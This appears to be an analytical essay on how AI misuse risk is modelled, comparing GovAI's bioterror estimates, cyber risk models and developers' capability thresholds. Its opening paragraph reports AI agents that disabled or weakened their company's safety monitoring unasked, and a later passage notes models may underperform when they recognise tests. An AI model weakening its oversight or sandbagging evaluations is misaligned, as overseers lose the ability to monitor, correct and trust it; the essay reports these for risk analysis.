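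Some harm may not need a willing person. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two later cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, although nobody had asked them to.

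## Risk models that multiply ability by willingness

A laboratory trial can show how many more people complete a task with AI's help. To turn that result into a number of attacks, someone has to estimate how many of those people would want to attack. Luca Righetti attempted this in a 2025 model for GovAI, a nonprofit research group. The model covers epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people and start when a lone attacker or a group of up to five makes and releases a virus. It excludes governments and larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo.

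### Six factors

The model extends the formula of people multiplied by ability and willingness to six factors. The *number of actors* counts people who have a given level of education and the $10,000 to $100,000 that a small laboratory might cost. *Laboratory success* is the share of them who could make a known virus in good working conditions. *Operational success* is the share of those who could still do it in the real world, where they would have to equip a laboratory and avoid detection. The *share who try* is the proportion who would spend at least a month working on such a weapon in a given year. The last two factors are the chance that a release causes an epidemic and the number of deaths if it does.

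Righetti then asks what would change if AI crossed two capability thresholds. AI would cross the first if a trial found that it enabled 10 more in every 100 science graduates to make a virus within three months. It would cross the second if it helped them write attack plans that a panel of security specialists rated satisfactory.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
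| Laboratory success before AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Laboratory success after AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Operational success, before and after | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Share who try each year before AI | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Share who try each year after AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

In the model, for all three groups, a release has a 20 per cent chance of causing an epidemic, and an epidemic kills 2.5 million people. With these values, the annual chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15 per cent before AI to 1.05 per cent after it. The 90 per cent intervals are very wide, at 0.02 to 1.4 per cent and 0.15 to 12.75 per cent respectively.

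Deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These figures are medians from a simulation in which a few very severe epidemics cause much of the harm, although GovAI calls them expected deaths, which normally means an average. Multiplying the central values gives about 4,300 deaths a year before AI and 34,000 after.

The second threshold, on attack plans, changes nothing in the table because Righetti assumes two effects cancel out: AI would help with practical planning, but it would also help less capable people through the laboratory stage, and they would be worse at everything that follows.

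### Checking the arithmetic

Anyone can multiply the values in the table and see which groups the risk comes from.

| | Able people before AI | Able people after AI | Annual risk before AI | Annual risk after AI | After AI, if willingness had not changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 20,000 | 40,000 | 0.12% | 0.24% | 0.24% |
| Science graduates | 66,000 | 726,000 | 0.04% | 0.87% | 0.44% |
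| Others | 66,000 | 660,000 | 0.01% | 0.26% | 0.13% |
| Total | 152,000 | 1.4 million | 0.17% | 1.4% | 0.8% |

The totals are close to the published ones. The second is somewhat higher, partly because GovAI gives two values for the operational success of people without doctorates, 33 per cent in its summary and 26 per cent in its detailed tables. With 26 per cent, the risk after AI is 1.1 per cent.

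GovAI's tables also mislabel the operational row as the percentage who "would still be caught or stopped". The calculation and the detailed discussion both treat it as the percentage who succeed, and the discussion explains why PhDs should do better. A reader who believed the label would use success rates of 33 per cent for PhDs and 67 per cent for everyone else. By coincidence, these also give 0.17 per cent before AI, but they give 2.4 per cent afterwards.

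AI changes who causes most of the risk in the model. Before AI, PhDs account for about 70 per cent of it, although fewer than one in a thousand people in the model have a PhD. Afterwards, science graduates account for over 60 per cent.

### How much of the rise is extra willingness

With AI, about nine times as many people have the ability, and the risk rises about eightfold. If the share who try had stayed the same, the risk would have risen less than fivefold, to 0.8 per cent. Nearly half of the eightfold increase therefore comes from the assumption that AI doubles willingness among everyone except PhDs.

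Righetti chose this doubling by judgement, reasoning that more people would try if they knew AI had greatly improved their chances. An increase is plausible among people who hold back because they expect to fail, but its size is a guess and could be too small. In this scenario, a science graduate's chance of laboratory success rises elevenfold, and in Becker's model of crime a much smaller improvement can raise the number of attempts from almost none to a great many.

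The other important assumption is that PhDs are ten times as willing as science graduates. Righetti argues that biologists have more reason to try because they are more aware of such weapons and more likely to succeed. If everyone able had been equally willing, and the risk before AI had been the same, the risk would have risen to 1.6 per cent without any doubling. The assumption therefore halves the effect of giving skill to novices.

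It also conflicts with the idea that long training filters out people who want to kill. Four of GovAI's reviewers thought that people with technical degrees were less likely to become radicalised, and two argued the opposite.

### Where the willingness figure comes from

Nobody can count the people who would start an epidemic if they could, so Righetti bases his estimate on people who have done something similar. One database lists 13 cases since 1993 of people pursuing biological agents other than toxins. If half of them had degrees, that is about one case a year per 100 million science graduates. He thinks most of these people would not have wanted an epidemic, but that many other cases probably never became public.

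He also uses plots to assassinate American presidents, for which GovAI's report gives two inconsistent rates. The main text gives 32 plots per 400 million person-years, or roughly 0.1 per million, while the appendix gives one plot per 400 million. The appendix is right, since there were 32 plots in nearly 80 years among an average of about 175 million adults. That is about 0.002 per million person-years, some 40 times lower than the rate in the main text.

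The model's figure for science graduates, 0.03 per million, is about three times the first estimate and a third of the second. If Righetti chose it as a midpoint between the two, the corrected comparison would give about 0.005 per million instead.

A third method starts from the number of Americans whose beliefs might justify causing an epidemic, then applies the rates at which other extremists turn to violence. It gives about one attempt per two billion person-years, which Righetti considers too low because many attackers have no clear ideology. The final estimate in the appendix on willingness is one in a billion for an ordinary person, a thirtieth of the model's figure for science graduates.

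Surveys did little to reduce the uncertainty about willingness. For science graduates, the answers ran from about 0.01 to 100 per million, a ten-thousandfold range. GovAI's 90 per cent interval for the number of science graduates is much narrower, from 10 million to 40 million.

Past cases provide a rough check on the model. If its rates apply to everyone in each group, they imply 0.6 serious attempts a year by science graduates and two by people without science degrees, most of them hopeless. Over thirty years, that is about 80 attempts, 18 of them by science graduates. Rose Hadshar, who compiled a database of past cases that Righetti used, found only about two science graduates between 1970 and 2024 who might have tried to cause an epidemic if they could. Hidden attempts could explain some of the gap. For one toxin, some specialists thought the true number of American cases was over 30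 times the public count.

### If willingness is ten times higher or lower

GovAI's intervals for PhDs and science graduates extend about tenfold in each direction, so errors of that size are well within the model's range of uncertainty.

| Share who try | Annual risk before AI | Annual risk after AI |
|---|---|---|
| As in the model | 0.17% | 1.4% |
| Ten times higher in every group | 1.7% | 14% |
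| Ten times lower in every group | 0.017% | 0.14% |
| Ten times lower, except among PhDs | 0.13% | 0.35% |
| One in a billion before AI and doubled after it, except among PhDs | 0.12% | 0.30% |

After AI, an epidemic of this kind would happen about every seven years at the higher figure and about every 700 years at the lower one. The historical record cannot show which figure is more accurate, because twenty years without such an epidemic would rule out only rates above about 15 per cent a year, far higher than any figure in the "before" column.

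An error that applied equally to all groups would leave the proportional rise at about eightfold, but an error that affected only novices would change it. In the last row, which uses the appendix's figure, risk rises by a factor of about two and a half, and PhDs account for 70 per cent of the increase. A developer who believed that row would worry mainly about AI's help to trained biologists, since a trial with beginners would cover only the smaller part of the increase.

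### How quickly would-be attackers give up

Success in the laboratory depends partly on persistence, so Righetti estimates how many people would drop out as a project dragged on. Of those who put in one month, he thinks about half would reach two months, a quarter would reach four and an eighth would reach eight. The share still working after *t* months is therefore about 1/*t*. His range for the share who continue each time the duration doubles is 35 to 70 per cent.

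The curve draws on past terrorist plots, surveys of experts and forecasters, and, as a sanity check, data on how long people stick with diets, online courses and New Year's resolutions. The plots could understate persistence, because police ended many of them and some plotters would have carried on for longer. They could also overstate it, because anyone who lost interest after a few weeks is unlikely to be in a database of plots.

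GovAI combines this curve with a survey in which the median estimate of a science graduate's chance of success was 0.8 per cent after three months of work, 3.5 per cent after six and 7 per cent after twelve. If 1,200 graduates each put in at least a month, about 200 would stop between three and six months, and one or two of them would succeed. Another 100 would stop between six and twelve months, with three or four successes, and the 100 who lasted a year would have about seven. That makes 12 successes in 1,200, or 1 per cent, and more than half come from the twelfth of graduates who lasted a year.

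An AI system that halved the time needed would roughly double the number of successes, because twice as many people would keep going long enough to succeed. Speed therefore helps an attacker even if the AI teaches only what a patient person could learn without it.

The curve also suggests that the 11 per cent may be too high. The trial that defines the threshold would reward people for succeeding within three months, and Righetti adds its gain of ten percentage points directly to the original 1 per cent. But he estimates that only a third of would-be attackers would keep trying for three months. If the gain applied only to that third, graduates' success rate would rise to about 4 per cent, and the annual risk after AI would be 0.8 per cent instead of 1.4. This correction may be too large, because people who worked for longer could gain more than ten points, and visible progress might keep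 some people from giving up.

### What the reviewers changed

Six specialists and five superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, reviewed the model in the spring of 2025 and entered their own values. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent a year, while Righetti's rose from 0.15 to 1.05 per cent. The specialists expected that 350,000 people would be able to make a virus with AI, about a third of his estimate of 981,000. The superforecasters' estimate of science graduates' willingness was about three times his.

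The reviewers also disagreed about whether AI would make people more willing to attempt harm. One considered raising the estimated share of people who try but decided that this was too speculative, and two others raised the same point. Another expected more attempts from every group, with the largest increase among science graduates.

The similar medians are weak support for the model, because the reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning before making their own estimates. Even so, some of their 90 per cent ranges did not overlap. In a larger survey, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters who had not seen his figures put the risk of a human-caused epidemic at about 0.3 per cent a year, rising to about 2 per cent after a similar advance in AI. Their estimates include laboratory accidents, which would make them higher. The survey isn't a fully independent check either, since Righetti used other answers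 from it to set some of the model's inputs.

### Models of cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are common enough that modellers can start from records of real attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of attacks ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by governments. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage in dollars.

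The baseline is a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help, which Murray and colleagues define as one where AI could not solve even the easiest task in the tests they use. They estimated it using case studies and data from police, government agencies and security companies, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. A specialist then reviewed each model. However, Murray and colleagues also report that GPT-4o solved five of the 40 tasks in one test in May 2024, so the later data may include a little help from AI. New data for a world without AI will also become harder to collect as more attackers use it.

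Righetti fixes the number of people and adjusts the share who try, whereas Murray and colleagues let AI change the number of attackers directly. The added attackers can include latent supply, meaning skilled people who had never found crime worthwhile, as well as beginners who have just acquired the skill. But the models count both groups in the same way, so they cannot show which one accounts for the increase.

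The number of attempts also depends on both ability and willingness. If attackers fail completely at the preparation stage, the models may count fewer attempts instead of a lower success rate. A rise in attempts could therefore mean that attackers have become more willing or more capable.

For one risk model, nine security experts estimated how each factor would change as AI solved harder test tasks. They had to infer from a test of skill how many criminals would take up a kind of attack, and their estimates of that number varied much more than their estimates of the chance of success. Some of that difference is expected because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of attackers can increase much further.

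For the other models, Murray and colleagues experimented with language models in place of experts. These simulated experts often predicted smaller increases in the number of attackers, attempts and damage than human experts did. The AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine models, and no single factor explained most of the increase. These estimates come from expert and simulated judgement, not observed attacks, but if they are right, a developer who measures only the chance of success will miss much of AI's effect.

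### Whether attackers would use the skill

Adam Swanda of Cisco, who worked on these risk models, had already co-written a critique of cyber testing in February 2025. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* argues that attackers adopt an AI tool if it cuts their costs, lets them reach more victims, needs little training or helps them get past defences. Tests of an AI model's capabilities don't directly measure any of these.

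AI-written phishing emails seemed to meet most of the criteria, but phishing did not obviously surge after ChatGPT was released. The FBI recorded no notable increase in 2023. An industry group that tracks phishing saw a steady rise until March 2023 and then a sudden fall, which it attributed to the closure of a free domain-name service. The critique concludes that writing the emails was probably not what limited phishing, and that a shortage of free web addresses apparently mattered more.

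Researchers may also test the wrong skill. The critique cites Herley's argument that some scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. A model that writes more convincing emails would be of little use to these scammers.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask. The models answered at least 90 per cent of them and were correct between a third and just over half of the time. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the danger as moderate because the models' help sped up familiar methods but didn't enable a complete beginner to carry out an attack. That assessment is out of date now that AI agents can break into AISI's hardest simulated network without human help.

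The argument about adoption has held up better. According to the critique, automating the work after a break-in would be more worrying, because it would save labour and let criminals attack on a larger scale. Six months later, Anthropic reported on the criminal who had used Claude Code to automate this work against at least 17 organisations.

The critique also addresses the objection that nobody can predict which skills attackers will adopt, so developers should test as many as possible for early warning. It concedes that its list of factors is incomplete, but argues that researchers have limited time and must choose what to study. Both points are reasonable. Broad testing helps developers notice a new ability, but it doesn't help them estimate how many attacks to expect.

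### Do the numbers give false precision?

Some specialists doubt that anyone should calculate the risk of terrorism in this way. GovAI's review of the debate notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached very different conclusions. It also cites JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, on why forecasts of rare events are hard to check. A model that predicts one epidemic in 600 years and a model that predicts one in 60 would both fit the record so far. One of Righetti's reviewers complained that the method seemed to compound errors, and said, "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

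Murray and colleagues reply that specific numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree, which verbal judgements do not. They accept that their own figures are still too uncertain to use in decisions. The error in the assassination rate supports their case. If Righetti had written only that very few people want to cause an epidemic, nobody could have found the mistake or worked out how much it might matter.

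But people often repeat an estimate without its range. "1.05 per cent" sounds like a measurement, although GovAI's range runs from 0.15 to 12.75 per cent. "Between one in 700 and one in eight" would be a fairer summary, and would make clear that the model cannot determine how strict a safeguard should be.

The objection is also stronger for some inputs than for others. Census and university records support estimates of the number of science graduates, and better trials could narrow the estimate of laboratory success. There is no comparable source for the share of people who try, and Righetti expects research to reduce uncertainty about that share less than about the other inputs, although governments may know of plots that the public does not.

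## How a capability threshold can allow for people who could but do not

The share of people who would attack, among those able to, is the least certain number in a risk model. AI developers have mostly left it out of their capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do or help somebody do.

### What the thresholds measure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without people once it has the right equipment.

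In cybersecurity, a High model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given a general goal.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, repeats the framework's wording for the Critical level in cyber and names GPT-6 Astra as the first model to reach that level.

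*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's wording with Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's policy of April 2026 has one threshold for models that significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapon. Another covers help to stronger actors, such as teams with expert support, whose weapons could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic has since changed its threshold for novel weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). The company has had no cyber threshold since February 2026, when it dropped a category whose level it had never settled.

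In Google DeepMind's September 2025 wording, the biology threshold covers uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". The cyber threshold uses the same phrase about harm.

| Threshold | Whose ability | Baseline | Intent or number of attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | Novices with a basic technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Absent |
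| OpenAI, biology, Critical | Experts, or the model alone | None | Absent |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | The model | "Existing" bottlenecks, with no date | Absent |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | The model with tools | None | Absent |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | None | Absent |
| Anthropic, novel weapons (April 2026) | Stronger actors, such as expert-backed teams | None | Absent |
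| Google DeepMind, biology | Actors with low to medium resources | Reference scenarios | Implicit in expected harm |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Anyone | A world without generative AI | Implicit in expected harm |

Only Google DeepMind's wording requires a view on how many people would attack, because it refers to expected harm, which depends on the number of attempts. It gives no figure for the number of attempts or for "severe scale", so an outsider cannot tell what the company assumes.

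OpenAI describes the danger behind its High biology threshold as a greater "likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks, but the threshold contains no estimate of either. OpenAI considers intent later, as one possible safeguard, and can argue that a model is safe to offer to certain users because they will not misuse it.

The three developers also classified their models differently in 2025. Anterola and colleagues report that OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology without definitive evidence that it had reached the threshold, and that Anthropic took a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its biology threshold. The models differed in ability, so the wording may explain only part of the difference in classification.

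### What the law counts as catastrophic

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk by its outcome. According to Anterola and colleagues, both laws cover risks of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Under SB 53, the harm must come from a single incident.

The risk of 50 deaths depends on whether anyone would try to cause them, so these definitions allow willingness to be considered. They do not set a level of AI ability at which safeguards must begin. SB 53 penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework, so a company's choice to measure only skill can have legal consequences.

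OpenAI defines severe harm much more narrowly, since it requires either thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Its financial figure is more than a hundred times the one in the two laws. In a separate document on its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI acknowledges that the older framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

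### The same uplift, two different harms

Suppose a developer wants strong safeguards on any model that would add more than $1 billion a year in expected harm. In a trial, its new model doubles a determined person's chance of success, from 10 to 20 per cent, at each of two crimes. One is extortion of small firms, with 200,000 attempts a year and $100,000 of damage per success. The other is sabotage of large industrial plants, with two attempts a year and $500 million of damage per success. These figures are all invented.

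| | Yearly harm before AI | Yearly harm with AI | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, success rate doubles | 200,000 × 10% × $100,000 = $2 billion | 200,000 × 20% × $100,000 = $4 billion | $2 billion |
| Sabotage, success rate doubles | 2 × 10% × $500 million = $100 million | 2 × 20% × $500 million = $200 million | $100 million |
| Extortion, attempts double | 200,000 × 10% × $100,000 = $2 billion | 400,000 × 10% × $100,000 = $4 billion | $2 billion |

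The measured uplift is the same for both crimes, but the model crosses the harm threshold for extortion and falls far short of it for sabotage. This is because hardly anyone attempts sabotage, even though each successful act does 5,000 times as much damage. A threshold based only on skill would treat the two results alike and overstate the risk of sabotage.

That judgement holds only while attempts stay rare. If AI doubled the success rate and encouraged more people to try, a rise from two attempts a year to 12 would put sabotage over the threshold.

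The last row of the table shows the opposite error. The model adds no skill, but it takes over tedious work, so the same criminals can attack twice as many firms. A lower chance of arrest could have the same effect by drawing in skilled people who had stayed out of crime. The added harm is again $2 billion, but a trial that compared success rates would show no uplift. The criminal who used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations may be a real example of harm that grew mainly because the model saved labour.

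OpenAI's High threshold for cyber partly covers this case because it mentions scale. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, notes that the threshold refers to "automating" and that AI might give human attackers a very large boost before it automates their work.

Overstating a risk also has drawbacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and warned that the extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including cyber defence. The company's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20 per cent, according to Constantin. Crossing a threshold need not lead to a ban, however. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's broad release on 3 September, two days after the company classed it as Critical, although access to its most advanced cyber abilities was more limited.

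### The case for measuring only skill

A developer can measure ability before it releases a model by running a trial like Active Site's, but it has no comparable way to find out how many people would commit mass murder if they could. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) observe in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that risk estimates for rare catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may produce a range too broad to set a clear threshold. GovAI's estimate of epidemic risk after AI, for instance, runs from 0.15 to 12.75 per cent a year.

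Motives can also change faster than safeguards. The wave of Kia thefts began within months of the videos, and a war or a new extremist movement could raise interest in attacks just as quickly. OpenAI needed several weeks to strengthen Astra's protections, even though it controlled the model. A developer that has published a model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, cannot take them back. An estimate that few people are willing to cause harm today is therefore a poor reason to release a model without safeguards.

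A skill-only threshold is also harder to manipulate. If the threshold also depended on how many people are willing to cause the harm, a company in a hurry could choose a conveniently low estimate, and nobody could prove it wrong. But when a company has promised to act if a certain share of novices succeed in a trial, an outside evaluator can repeat it.

A developer who ignores willingness still assumes a value for it. Raman and colleagues note that capability thresholds can implicitly set a tolerance for risk. Suppose that a developer would accept at most one extra attack in a thousand years, and that every attempt succeeds. If it adds safeguards only once a model makes a million more people able to attack, it is acting as if at most one able person in a billion attacks each year. If it adds them at 10,000 people, it is acting as if as many as one in 10 million could.

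If one able person in 10 million attacks each year, and the developer waits until a million people are able before it acts, it has accepted an average of one attack every ten years, even if it never thought about either figure.

The reply is right about the logic, but a skill test is still needed. A developer can keep the test as the trigger and publish the level of willingness it assumed when choosing the passing mark, so that other people can dispute that figure. Because motives can shift quickly, the developer should use a figure near the high end of the plausible range, in keeping with Raman and colleagues' advice to build in a margin of safety.

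### Thresholds in expected harm

Anterola and colleagues try to express different companies' thresholds in a common unit, expected harm per year. Like Murray and colleagues, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage for each type of attack. The harm that AI adds is the difference between the totals with and without AI.

They then adjust for how the developer releases the model. Public access through the developer's service counts as 1, and restricted access counts as less. Published weights can count as more, because users can copy the model and remove its safeguards.

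The baseline for cyberattacks is an estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year without AI, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues divide this among ten types of attack. Their main evidence of AI ability comes from a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. No model from before 2026 completed all the steps, but GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten.

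They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion of harm a year. Phishing, business email fraud and ordinary malware, which mostly require little skill, account for 73 per cent of that. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, restrictions would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access. Restricting the model to use inside the company is the only option that clearly meets this limit, though limited access for trusted customers might meet it if independent audits showed that the restrictions worked.

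This method separates attempts from success, so readers can see which assumptions about attackers the result depends on. It also accounts for a model being more dangerous when anyone can use it than when only a few vetted customers can.

The numbers are weak. Anterola and colleagues say they chose most of the inputs by judgement and fitted the baseline to add up to $500 billion, so the large share from low-skill crime is partly a product of the model. They assume how many extra attacks AI would prompt, and the 2026 counts of exploited flaws cannot be used to check that assumption because they do not include attempts or victims. The model also leaves out AI's help to defenders. If that help cancelled all the added low-skill crime, $18.25 billion would remain.

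The comparison with $1 billion is also loose, as they acknowledge, because their total covers a year of mostly small crimes, while SB 53 concerns a single incident. In the invented example above, extortion adds $2 billion a year, but no single incident comes close to meeting the law's definition.

Two risks can also have the same average harm but very different worst outcomes. A 1-in-1,000 chance of $1 trillion in damage has the same expected value as a certain loss of $1 billion, but a government could reasonably demand stricter safeguards against the first.

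Anterola and colleagues propose a cyber threshold that measures only skill. A model would reach the lowest level by completing the 32-step network at a fixed computing budget. They say this trigger would stand even if the dollar figures changed. The harm model explains why the ability matters but does not determine where the threshold is set.

The threshold requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to prevent one lucky run from triggering it. With the statistical method specified, however, the lower end is above zero after any success. One completion in ten attempts gives a lower limit of about 0.25 per cent, which would still trigger the threshold.

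They conclude that nobody can yet set such a threshold in biology. There are too few attacks to estimate a baseline, and no existing test combines independent validation, coverage of the whole process and room for models to improve. They instead describe a future threshold, which a model would cross if simulations gave at least a one-in-ten chance that the model multiplied an attacker's probability of success by more than a chosen factor, such as two. The gain would have to come in the hands-on stages, where they think the real obstacles lie, and not only in planning.

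That proposal leaves out the number of attempts. A model that doubled the chance of success would cross the threshold whether people made ten attempts a year or one in a century. Willingness matters most for rare attacks, but even a method based on expected harm relies on skill instead for those attacks, because nobody has a reliable figure for the number of attempts.

### Separate thresholds for novices and experts

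OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology thresholds already distinguish novices from experts, but they also differ in the type of weapon. The lower thresholds cover novices who make known weapons, and the upper ones mostly cover experts who make new or far worse ones. An expert who uses AI to make a known weapon faster fits neither description well. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, the attacker was an expert who used a known agent.

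Separate thresholds for novices and experts for the same weapon would close this gap and let a developer allow for differences in the groups' size and willingness to attack. Suppose there are 10 million novices and 10,000 experts, and each expert is 100 times as likely to attack. A model raises novices' success rate from zero to 1 per cent and experts' from 50 to 75 per cent. This makes 100,000 novices and 2,500 experts newly able to succeed, but the experts add two and a half times as many expected attacks as the novices.

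If the novices and the experts were equally willing to attack, the novices would add 40 times as many attacks. A developer therefore needs to judge how much more willing one group is than the other before setting the two passing marks. GovAI's reviewers disagreed even about which group was more willing.

Experts are also scarce and expensive to recruit, so trials with them tend to be small. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic's expert trials found a 1.82-fold gain with Claude Opus 4 and a 1.97-fold gain with Opus 4.5, just below the company's preset limit of 2. Anthropic later judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Without confidence intervals, nobody can tell whether these differences are real. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and perform below their ability.

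Even so, a small expert trial is better than none, provided the company treats a result just below the limit as uncertain rather than as a pass.

### Tests of cost and speed

A developer could also measure how much time and money a task takes with and without AI. If skilled testers succeed equally often either way but finish in four hours with AI instead of 40 without it, the model could greatly increase the number of attacks. These tests address the error in the last row of the table, and a developer can run them before release.

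Allowing for people who could cause a harm but do not would require little change of principle. When OpenAI decides which dangers to track, it considers whether somebody could already cause the harm "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". It could consider the same things when it sets the level of a threshold.

Results on tests that seem to measure only ability also depend on how much is spent on running the model. Anterola and colleagues note that models got up to 59 per cent further on the 32-step network when their budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the units of text they process. A threshold is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies a budget. OpenAI found that Astra was more capable than its predecessor and used tokens much more efficiently. If a later model were no more capable but cost a tenth as much to run, a test that measured only success would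 show no change.

It is hard to decide how large a saving is dangerous. A tenfold fall in cost matters a lot if it turns a loss into a profit, but it may add few attacks if the crime was already profitable or remains unprofitable. Cheaper work also helps defenders. In biology, a saving might matter little to people who have no wish to attack, although a shorter project would give colleagues and police less time to notice it. Cost tests are therefore most useful for crimes committed for money, where researchers can estimate how much an attacker could make from each victim.

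### Triggers tied to misuse or prices

A developer could strengthen a model's safeguards when misuse appears, instead of guessing how many people would misuse it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that small-scale misuse will probably happen and be noticed before large-scale misuse, and that a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers. Observed misuse also shows whether people will actually use an ability, which a laboratory trial cannot show.

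Monitoring for misuse and withdrawing the model when it is found works much better for common crimes than for rare ones. Suppose a developer has a 20 per cent chance of detecting each case of misuse. If criminals use its model for 1,000 frauds, it will detect about 200. If terrorists use it for two biological plots, there is a 64 per cent chance that it will detect neither. The first plot could also cause the catastrophe, and withdrawing the model afterwards would not help those who had already died. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot withdraw the model or monitor how people use it.

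Market prices might give an earlier warning. If the price of one kind of exploit halved soon after a model's release, many more people might have become able to make one. But exploit prices also change for other reasons, such as higher demand, and biological weapons have no public market. A price fall is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a stable price is poor evidence that a model is safe.

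Misuse triggers should add to safeguards already in place. A company could begin with light restrictions against fraud and tighten them as reports came in, but it would need strong safeguards against the misuse of pathogens before the first report. Anterola and colleagues suggest that the incident reports required by the EU AI Act and SB 53 could eventually improve estimates of how often attacks happen.

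### When the baseline moves

If a developer compares each model with the previous one, a series of small gains can add up without any model reaching the threshold. Suppose a company requires stronger safeguards when a model doubles a novice's chance of success, and each new model raises that chance by 20 per cent. No model doubles the chance relative to its predecessor, but the fourth has more than doubled it relative to the original baseline, and the tenth has multiplied it by about six.

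Anthropic's expert trials show how much the comparison matters. Opus 4.5's 1.97-fold gain was almost at the limit, but only about 8 per cent higher than Opus 4's.

OpenAI avoids this problem in its High biology threshold by fixing the baseline at the tools available in 2021. Among its other thresholds, only those for AI self-improvement have such a date. Under the OpenAI framework, a model adapted from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capability has risen significantly. Someone has to compare these adapted models with a fixed point from time to time, because several insignificant rises could add up to a significant one.

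A fixed baseline is also flawed, because few people in 2026 are limited to the tools of 2021. Comparing a new model with those tools gives it credit for help that an attacker can already get from another company. If a free model with no safeguards gives the same help, restricting the new one may prevent very few attacks.

If every company subtracts what its competitors' models already offer, nobody is responsible for the models' combined effect. Two companies that release equally capable models in the same week could each correctly say that their own model adds nothing to what the other provides, even though the two models together may have made a million people able to cause harm.

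OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and publicly acknowledge the change, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. These conditions prevent a company from quietly matching the weakest competitor, but standards could still fall gradually if several companies adopted the same rule and each kept its safeguards only slightly stronger than a weaker competitor's.

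The wording of thresholds can also change. Anthropic has dropped its cyber category and changed its threshold for novel weapons. It also updated its policy on 2 April with two clarifications that it said did not significantly change the substance. A company may have good reasons for each revision, but outsiders can follow the cumulative effect only if the company reports how each new model would have fared under the old wording.

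When developers are deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, is better because it counts every gain since then. A current baseline is better for estimating how much harm a particular safeguard would prevent. It should also include any change in people's willingness to attack, because a model no more capable than last year's can lead to more harm if more people now want to use it for an attack.
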